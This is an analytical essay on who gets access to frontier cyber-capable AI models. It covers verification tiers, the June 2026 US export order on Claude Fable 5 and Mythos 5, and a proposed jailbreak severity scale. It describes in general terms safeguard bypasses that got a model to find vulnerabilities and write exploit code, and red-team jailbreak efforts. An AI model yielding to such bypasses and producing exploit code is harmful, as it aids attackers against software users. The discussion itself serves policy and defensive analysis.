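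The aim was to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had equally good models. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw, which the maintainers have since fixed, let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Choosing organisations by the importance of their software probably protects many people for each user admitted, because one repair reaches everyone who installs the update.

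Choosing who gets access also gives the AI company power over a market. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models is now part of what gives cybersecurity companies a competitive advantage, and that the AI companies help decide which defenders get it. Two of Glasswing's launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. A smaller competitor without access could reasonably object, even if Anthropic had good reasons for each choice.

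Anthropic also shares some of the benefits of Mythos without giving users direct access to the model. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, one service gives users only certain outputs, such as a vulnerability or a patch, requires a person to approve each fix, and rejects requests to carry out an attack. This seems a good arrangement for a company that wants its own code checked, but somebody who builds security tools may need to work with the model directly.

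### What users must prove

Suppose that identity checks leave only two attackers' requests among the 10,000 in the invented example, and that the classifier's error rates stay the same. Lowering the refusal threshold from 50 to 30 would then refuse nearly 19,000 more defenders' requests for each extra attacker's request it stopped. A company can therefore justify a much narrower margin for verified users, provided that the few attackers who pass the checks aren't unusually dangerous.

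Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Daybreak, the current form of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, both work this way. Anthropic reorganised its programme into three tiers on 6 October 2026 and moved Glasswing's members to the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and the overview of Daybreak by OpenAI set out these terms:

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers | What applicants must show |
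|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity, a description of the work, basic account security |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | A record of security testing, background checks, stronger account security |
| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Authority to test such systems, and why Red Team access is not enough |
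| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work such as code review and incident response | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a physical security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Separate approval with stronger verification |

OpenAI applies tighter limits to its strongest models. Blue users get fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but only Red users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra. Using GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work, requires Red access and a further approval. OpenAI says it is working on extending Astra's looser safeguards to Blue users.

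Both companies require evidence for some of what customers claim. To get Red Team access, an established testing firm can cite a public credit for finding a vulnerability or an industry accreditation. A smaller firm that has neither must show at least a year of business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent client reference or redacted report. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check in a public registry, and says that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. But applicants only have to attest to their security controls, such as background checks, without having to prove them.

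These rules favour organisations over skilled individuals. An independent researcher who earns a living from bug bounties (company rewards for reporting flaws) can get Defense access, which covers confirming a vulnerability, but can't apply for the tier that covers writing exploits. OpenAI has a similar restriction, although some individuals have Red access as an exception. The restriction probably keeps out some attackers who could pass an identity check, but it also keeps out people whose published work is better evidence of skill than a company certificate.

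Anthropic says it may turn an organisation down if the organisation could pass the capabilities on or be compelled to provide access to them. It is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. For Specialized access, it reviews every new organisation with the US government, so an electricity company outside the US that wants to test its own grid depends partly on American officials for access.

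A company's checks continue after verification. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor safety, and its verification programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default. Some customers are exempt from data retention, which matters to security firms because their prompts may contain details of flaws their clients haven't fixed. Daybreak approval does not include such an exemption. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the company's checks won't prevent all misuse, which is a good reason to keep monitoring people who have passed them.

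Some researchers blocked by the safeguards have defended the system. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) had a request blocked in the morning and won approval that afternoon. The researcher thought the system had worked properly both times, since the requester's identity was unknown in the morning and known by the afternoon. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compared verification with the checks banks make on their customers. Banks confirm each customer's identity, learn what that customer's normal activity looks like, and watch riskier customers more closely. The comparison is useful, but normal activity is harder to define for a security researcher, whose work changes with every job and often resembles an attack, than for a bank customer, whose payments can be compared with years of similar ones.

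### Removal and appeal

Anthropic's terms let it "review, narrow, or withdraw" access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic alone decides whether a customer has violated them and whether to act. One specific ground for removal is using the programme to serve customers without approval. An organisation that exceeds its limit on users loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

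Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* also describes an appeal form for people who think the company has wrongly suspended or terminated their account, and its safeguards team can then investigate. The form helps people who have lost their whole account, but someone who loses only a verification tier still has an open account.

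OpenAI says in its troubleshooting guide that individuals can lose Daybreak approval if they turn off the required account security or no longer have a qualifying security key. They can correct the problem, verify their identity again and reapply, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval. Its support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, so someone who fails because of a mistake in the checks may not know what to correct.

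In the OpenAI forum discussion *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, some users with approved Blue access reported that it had vanished in August 2026, in several cases on 19 August and without warning. One said they had used it for more than a month. According to this user, support staff confirmed a technical fault and told them to reapply, but the new check found them ineligible, and support could not restore the earlier result. Another user reported failing three times and then being unable to start the process again.

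OpenAI apologised and told affected users to reapply under its current requirements. It said it had corrected a fault in its verification process and then removed access from the affected accounts. The fault may therefore have let in people who should have failed the original check. If so, OpenAI had grounds to check them again, but it could have had a person review cases where a second automated check contradicted the first. The users' behaviour while they had access was better evidence than most new applicants can offer.

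### Who owns the customer

A company can lose access because of its owner, even if its staff and work pass every check. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority owners from regions where it doesn't offer its services, such as China, even if the companies operate elsewhere. A Singapore software firm that is 60% owned by a Chinese company would lose access even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore and none had ever misused the model.

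The likely reason for the majority-ownership test is that somebody could compel an organisation to share its access, which is the reason Anthropic now gives for caution about cyber access. A government could press a parent company to instruct its subsidiary to share. The test is fairly easy to apply from company records, and customers can know in advance whether they qualify. It is also crude, because an investor can sometimes control a company with less than half of its shares, while a majority owner may not interfere in the business. The firm in Singapore could presumably regain access by changing its owners, but not through good conduct.

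OpenAI's decision about Cursor, a coding tool that offers developers a choice of AI models, depended on the conduct of its new owner. Shah and Kalia (2026) of Reuters report that SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, agreed in June 2026 to buy the startup behind Cursor for $60 billion in shares. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August (Channel Insider, *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and would not supply new ones before then.

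OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. It cites Twitter's breach of its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk's admission under oath in 2026 that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Both companies are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI added that it had a new level of accountability for how customers used Astra, and that its contract gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

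Past breaches by companies under the same control are relevant evidence, and stronger evidence than where a parent company is based. But OpenAI didn't accuse Cursor itself of any wrongdoing, and it praised Cursor's team after nearly four years of working together. It also didn't say what misuse it feared or what assurances would have changed its mind. SpaceX could have offered an outside audit, for example, or a separate contract that kept its other businesses from using the models. OpenAI stated no condition for restoring access, so Cursor doesn't know what it would have to do to regain it.

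OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withdraw from Cursor, which competes with its own coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision makes access to models a means of competing. The safety concern could still be valid, but the commercial motive is a reason to have it checked independently.

OpenAI limited the disruption by giving about 11 weeks' notice, the longest its contract allowed. According to IDC, developers can also keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own access keys. Those developers would deal with OpenAI directly, so OpenAI could cut off one who broke its terms without cutting off everyone who uses Cursor.

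## The June 2026 US export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government overrode Anthropic's decisions about who could use its models. The Commerce Department required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the US government had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market.

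### From release to restoration

The government had seemed to prefer a voluntary approach. On 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the order created a way for AI companies to cooperate voluntarily with the government when they release frontier models. Section 2(d) set up a clearinghouse for federal agencies to coordinate their handling of cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the order credited the administration with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a binding restriction by private letter.

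Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes thousands of hours of pre-launch testing in which the US government, UK AISI and private organisations tried to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers still found a way past them. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) relays press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about this. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so a false alarm could have cost Amazon money too.

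At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The licence requirement took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic shut both models down within hours. It complained that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

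Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the finding with the government and Amazon and trained a classifier to block the technique. On 26 June, Lutnick's second letter exempted certain trusted partners, listed in an annex, from the controls on Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's. But the partners were all US organisations, so Project Glasswing's foreign members had to wait, and the letter did not ease the controls on Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

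### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order covered both sending the model outside the United States and releasing it to a foreign national inside the country. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French student in Boston would still have had access. An online service usually has a customer's email address and payment card details, but neither shows citizenship. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

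Business customers made this harder because Anthropic sells access to a company, which passes it on to its staff and may build the model into products for its own customers. Anthropic can know that the company is American without knowing who is using the model. Legion LegalTech, which later sued over the order, is a California company whose developers include Canadians working from Canada.

This explanation is convincing for Fable 5, which Anthropic described as a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It is weaker for Mythos 5, which only a few organisations had. Anthropic could have asked each of them to restrict the model to US persons, as defence contractors do with controlled documents. But that might have taken days, and export law gave Anthropic good reason to stop access before working out the details. Reddie suggests the shutdown may also have served a political purpose,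 and a total shutdown did make the order more visible than a partial one would have.

The order also cut off people who were trying to make the models safer. UK AISI was still evaluating them when it lost access, according to The Next Web. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that barring foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, argued that the order hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. An exemption for Anthropic's foreign staff came two weeks later and applied only to Mythos 5, although the reported bypass concerned Fable 5.

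### What the bypass showed

According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 in a way that made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how somebody could exploit the flaw. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the government's side in public, and Rozenshtein summarised it. The two accounts differ on almost everything that would justify the order:

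| | The government's account, as Sacks gave it | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass produced | The "operability of a cyber weapon" | Minor flaws that other public models can also find |
| What the researchers were doing | Demonstrating a grave weakness, as a trusted partner of both sides | Routine defensive security work |
| What happened before the order | Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused | Officials gave only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass |
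| Whether the order was justified | Yes, because Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety | No, because the same standard would halt almost every new release |

Both columns come from interested parties. Sacks was defending an administration he had worked for, and Anthropic had a product to get back on the market. The claim that Anthropic refused to act rests on Sacks's word, and Anthropic's statements of 12 and 30 June don't mention a request to act.

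Anthropic's best evidence is its report that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named in its test of the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. If this is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and didn't say how it prompted the other models or how many attempts they needed. Those details matter because a model can find a flaw much more easily when someone has pointed it to the right piece of code.

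The comparison also covers only the results the Amazon researchers got from the model. Someone who pushed harder with the same bypass might get more dangerous ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the cyber abilities unique to Mythos. That claim is more important but harder to prove, because testers would have to show that the technique fails on difficult targets as well as that it succeeds on easy ones.

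Anthropic's description of the finding changed between its two statements. On 12 June it mentioned only a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it also mentioned the exploit code, but still called the work routine and defensive. A day or so later it published the categories that Fable 5's classifiers use. Writing exploits falls under high-risk dual use, which the classifiers are meant to block for now. By that standard, the safeguards should have blocked the exploit code, even if it was harmless in this case.

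Anthropic had some outside support. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and said that the Amazon team had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a researcher who saw the work and rejected the word "jailbreak", though this may be the same person. He also reports that a group of cybersecurity experts wrote to the government asking it to reverse the order. These experts' views are good evidence that the Amazon researchers meant no harm, but weaker evidence about danger, since an attacker looking for flaws would ask much the same questions.

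CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing body, is the most authoritative source, but its conclusion has been reported only by Anthropic. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI also verified the 99% success rate that Anthropic reported for its retrained classifier, but Anthropic claims in its post only that CAISI agreed the safeguards were strong.

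A later outside test supports the same conclusion. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes attempts to make four leading models assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but testers broke those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. FAR.AI published these results in late July, after Anthropic had retrained its classifier, so they can't show how strong Fable 5's safeguards were when Lutnick sent his letter. They suggest a government worried about weak safeguards should have looked at other companies too. The US government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities.

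### Other reported concerns

The Amazon report explains the order on Fable 5 better than the order on Mythos 5. Mythos already had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic relied on choosing its users carefully, so a way around Fable's safeguards didn't reveal a new weakness in Mythos. According to a news report described by Hoefer, officials acted partly because they worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might reverse-engineer it or train another model on its answers. This would fit both the choice of models and the letter's references to military intelligence. But the news report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

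UK AISI's work may also have alarmed officials. News Anyway repeats a report that, four days before the order, the head of the institute's red team said the team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. A universal jailbreak would unlock a class of harmful behaviour, while the Amazon technique unlocked one narrow kind. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true, since the team could have made progress without completing one. News Anyway is not very reliable, though, because the same article wrongly reports that Fable 5 was already back online.

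Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the two sides were in court. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. All this gave people a reason to doubt the order, though it doesn't prove that Commerce acted in bad faith. The government could have answered those doubts by publishing its evidence. Just Security urged Commerce to explain the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other models had the same weakness.

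### Uplift or capability

Even if the two sides had agreed on the facts, they might have disagreed about whether they justified the order. Hoefer distinguishes two theories of control. Under the incremental-risk theory, the government restricts a model only if the model lets an adversary do much more than existing tools allow. Under the capability-based theory, it restricts any model that has a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a strong defence under the first theory but nearly irrelevant under the second.

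A reasonable argument for the capability-based theory is that a government can't take back a dangerous ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may mean acting too late. The theory is also easier to apply, because officials only have to test one model and don't need to know what every other model can do. But almost every leading model has some sensitive ability, so a government that applied the theory consistently would have to control GPT-5.5 as well, and perhaps Claude Haiku 4.5.

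Uplift is the better test for a model that is already on sale, because an attacker who loses access could quickly switch to an equally good product. The capability-based theory makes more sense before release, when a delay harms users less and nobody has yet seen what the public can get the model to do.

Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models. He wanted these decisions to rely on third-party assessment, with protection against political favouritism. So the company accepted that a government might sometimes have to stop a release, but objected to the evidence and the procedure in this case.

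### The two legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for something the general rules would otherwise allow. According to Just Security, such letters usually concern sales of chips or chip-making equipment to specific Chinese customers, and often come before a public restriction. This one applied to every foreign person. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited two sources of authority.

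The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A model that finds software flaws better than most human experts could plausibly count as such a technology, but it is hard to work out what Anthropic exports when someone in Toronto types a question.

Anthropic sends users the models' answers but doesn't export the weights, which stay on its servers. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest example of controlled technology, but a control on them would have affected foreign staff at Anthropic, not ordinary users. Some answers might be controlled technology if they contained information necessary to develop a controlled cyber tool. But the letter named the two models, not a category of answers, and Harvard Law Review notes that the letter didn't identify any controlled item that the answers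 would help someone make.

The government's remaining argument is that access to the model is itself an export. Under the EAR, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS's older opinions on remote access to software also weigh against the government's argument, as does a House-passed bill that would give BIS this power.

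Commerce could reply that access reveals more than it seems to, because a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes do this, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model one either. The comparison is good but imperfect, since distillation is now a routine way to train models and may recover more of what makes the original valuable.

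Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have used the EAR's exclusion for published software. This argument looks weaker because the exclusion requires that people can pass the material on without restriction. Anthropic sold access to Fable 5 widely but never let the public copy the model.

The second ground is a rule on military intelligence. BIS can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the government a factual basis for this concern. But the order also covers people who aren't military-intelligence users in those countries, such as a Canadian lawyer in Canada. The letter didn't explain which intelligence uses the models made possible.

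The order did not restrict Americans, which weakens one defense Commerce could offer for the wider ban, that it guards against Chinese agents posing as Canadians. Such agents could probably pose as Americans too. A ban limited to the listed countries would have been easier to defend in court, but it would have changed little because Anthropic already refused to serve China.

Other laws would not obviously have worked better. US sanctions law covers services more broadly, and the Treasury already bans some cloud services to Russia, but sanctions law also forbids restrictions on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The administration had abandoned the Diffusion Rule, so that rule's control on model weights was not available either. Rozenshtein called the order's legal basis plausible three days after it was issued, before anyone outside had read the letter. Harvard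 Law Review had the text when it called the legal basis "novel and uncertain", and its assessment seems better.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech's software for drafting court documents is built on Anthropic's models. On 23 June the company sued the US government in federal court in Washington, in the first legal challenge to the order. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and said that losing the model had done it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, because it could never recover the market position it lost to competitors during a suspension. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

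MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the order exceeded the government's authority under the Export Control Reform Act. In its complaint, Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials. Anthropic was not a party to the lawsuit, and when reporters asked about the case, it thanked the administration for helping to resolve the matter.

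The court never ruled on any of this, because Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims by 7 July (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Legion had sued on the eleventh day of the 18-day order. Few courts could decide a new question of export law in the week that remained, so a short suspension can do a lot of damage without being reviewed. Commerce could still send another company the same kind of letter, with no judgment for or against the practice.

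### What Anthropic promised the government

On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic announced several commitments. When a new model materially advances abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give government partners earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help them test both. It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the fixes. It will also show them its threat reports before publication and take part in the clearinghouse that the June executive order created.

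Anthropic also promised dedicated research teams and significant computing power for government testing, and said it would work towards a voluntary industry-wide security standard. Some of this extends nearly two years of earlier testing with the government. The early access is the most useful part, because it lets officials raise concerns before millions of people depend on a model.

It is hard to tell how voluntary these promises were. Anthropic made them while the government controlled its two best products, and its post doesn't say whether they were a condition for lifting the order or which step satisfied officials. The new classifier is the most obvious candidate, since it addressed the reported technique. But if the weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, blocking the technique in Fable 5 made little difference to safety. Another company that received such a letter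 wouldn't know what it had to do to get the order lifted.

Under this arrangement, the government also tests the models, decides whether companies may sell them, and uses them itself. An agency that wants to keep a capability to itself may not be the best judge of whether others should have it. The Next Web reports that the administration had earlier opposed wider civilian access to Mythos while the National Security Agency (NSA) kept using it.

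### The jailbreak severity score

Anthropic argued that the dispute had grown partly because there was no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. The company and its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a standard modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Scorers judge a jailbreak on four points:

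- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. A top score means expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or task the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
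- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero.

Scorers add up the four scores to get a level. But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Scorers can also raise the calculated level, but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical new flaw in popular software, if nobody could fix it soon, or if it became more dangerous when combined with another jailbreak.

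The baseline for capability gain changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have scored highly, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the attacker would gain nothing.

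### Scoring two jailbreaks

Suppose someone posts a short prompt on a public forum. Anyone who pastes it into a certain model can get it to find unknown flaws in many kinds of software and write working attacks, including some that no other model could produce. The table compares this hypothetical jailbreak with the Amazon finding, based on Anthropic's account of that finding.

| | Amazon finding | Invented jailbreak |
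|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, if weaker models can do the same | Highest |
| Breadth | Low: several flaws, one kind of task | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | Unclear: exploit code in one case | High: works at the first attempt |
| Discoverability | Disputed | Highest: already public |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic's examples range from CJS-0, for a demonstration of a common database attack that anyone could find in a tutorial, to CJS-4, for a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

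The Amazon finding is much less certain than its score of zero suggests. If a government scorer believed the exploit code would save an attacker a little time and gave it 1 for capability gain, the other scores would also count. If those were 1, 2 and 2, a one-point disagreement would raise the total from 0 to 6. Anthropic's rule makes sense for a jailbreak that adds nothing, but it makes the total depend heavily on whether a scorer sees no gain or a very small one.

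Scorers could also disagree about who the attacker is. Under the draft, they consider whether a jailbreak helps experts as well as novices. A simple exploit might help a novice but would not help an expert who could write it themselves. A government worried about many unskilled criminals would therefore give a higher score than one worried about a foreign intelligence service.

Discoverability is even less settled, because the draft could support either the lowest or the highest score. Amazon reported the technique privately, which suggests a score of zero. But Anthropic described it on 12 June as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. Many programmers would try that without help, and the draft gives the highest score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public.

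The score also leaves out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. CVSS has a similar weakness. It rates how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or what it would damage in a particular organisation. For this reason the US government recently stopped using CVSS scores to set its agencies' deadlines for fixing flaws.

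A company that does the scoring when its own product is at risk has an obvious reason to choose zero, and Resilient Cyber would rather have an independent standards body own the framework. Outside researchers can at least supply evidence through a channel Anthropic opened on HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, where anyone can submit a suspected cyber jailbreak of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes the channel as unusually transparent, because researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may tell other affected companies. But the channel doesn't pay researchers or cover biological or chemical weapons.

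Some kind of grading is still necessary, because no developer can promise a model without jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber describes a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. A government that withdrew every model with a known jailbreak would eventually withdraw them all. The proof doesn't show that jailbreaks must be easy to find, so a company can't use it to excuse weak safeguards.

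### The later framework and the government's process

The Frontier Model Forum took over the idea from Anthropic and published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes four scores, each from 0 to 3, with the capability gain setting both a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December. The ceiling should help with cases like the Amazon finding, since a jailbreak with a very small capability gain could no longer reach a high rating just by being easy and well known. The ceiling also makes the capability score matter even more, so scorers will need an agreed list of the tools attackers already have.

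The Forum is a more neutral host for the framework than a single company would be, but it is not independent. Kumari notes in *Explained* that its members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Developers are therefore still writing the scale for their own products. The framework also covers only cybersecurity safeguards.

A severity rating doesn't determine how a government should respond. Anthropic has said it will start work immediately on fixes for the most severe jailbreaks, and has set up round-the-clock monitoring of reports. Hoefer observed in June that CAISI could already test models, but that there was no published standard connecting its findings to restrictions. To fill this gap, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, proposed that the government collect jailbreak reports in one place, judge their severity and respond accordingly. CAISI and the NSA would also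 meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, another AI developer released new models only to a small group of partners because the government had informally asked it to. The developer had shared the partners' names with officials. According to Mayer Brown, the company called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". An informal request is less disruptive than a sudden shutdown because nobody loses a tool they already rely on, but customers excluded from the release have no order to challenge in court.

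BIS's November rule on remote access to chips does not appear to cover access to models. In June, Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category on its control list for newly sensitive items, to publish the technical thresholds that concern it. Developers could then test a model against the thresholds before release, and Commerce would have to apply them to every company whose model exceeded them.

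## Safety research and evaluation shared between rival states

Governments sometimes help a rival make a dangerous technology safer, because an accident in the rival's country could harm their own people. In the early 1960s the United States described the basic design of permissive action links to the Soviet Union. These locks stop a nuclear weapon from detonating unless someone enters an authorised code. Leaders in both countries wanted to prevent a rogue officer from starting a war.

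Some researchers hope the United States and China can share AI safety work for the same reason. This is harder than sharing warhead locks, because many AI safety methods also make a model more useful, while a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful.

### Why PALs went to one rival and not to others

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why the United States could share PALs with the Soviet Union. Both sides saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

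*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the US think tank RAND, adds that American and Soviet experts had a history of dealing with each other, but the United States had no such history with China or Pakistan. RAND considers this an obstacle to sharing PALs with those two countries, even though other circumstances tended to favour sharing.

US officials also worried that sharing PALs with Pakistan would increase the danger. A government that trusts its control over its weapons may keep more of them ready to launch. Suppose a PAL halves the daily chance of an unauthorised detonation while a weapon is ready, but the government keeps its weapons ready three times as often. The overall risk becomes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times what it was. In this example, the PAL reduces the risk only if readiness less than doubles, so a state that shares a safety device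 has to predict how the recipient will respond to it.

Rivals have other reasons to cooperate. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory, which reduces the chance that one misreads another's military activity. The United States and Russia shared the cost of the International Space Station. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country alone could remove the risk that a machine would make that decision.

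### The four risks

Universities and companies already have rules for working with foreign partners. They check names against sanctions lists, look for military links and consult the Commerce Control List. Bucknall and colleagues argue that these checks focus too little on the technology itself and propose four questions to ask about any joint project on AI safety.

The first is whether the project could advance the global frontier, meaning the best AI capabilities anyone has. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, made models both safer and more useful. A state might object to such an advance because it wants the gain for itself, or because it doesn't want anyone to have the new capability. The second objection would apply even if the state did the research alone.

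The second question is whether the project could help a rival catch up. If the leading country explains a method it already uses, the rival moves closer to the global frontier, which stays where it is. A new discovery that both countries receive at the same time could instead advance the frontier without changing the gap between them.

Third, the project could expose sensitive information about other strategic technology. To estimate how much damage an AI model could do to a country's power grid, for example, researchers may need to know where the grid is weak.

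Cooperation could give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software or using computing supplied for safety research to build something dangerous.

### Why verification and protocols come out as easier

Bucknall and colleagues apply the four risks to four areas of work:

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances a rival | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
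|---|---|---|---|---|
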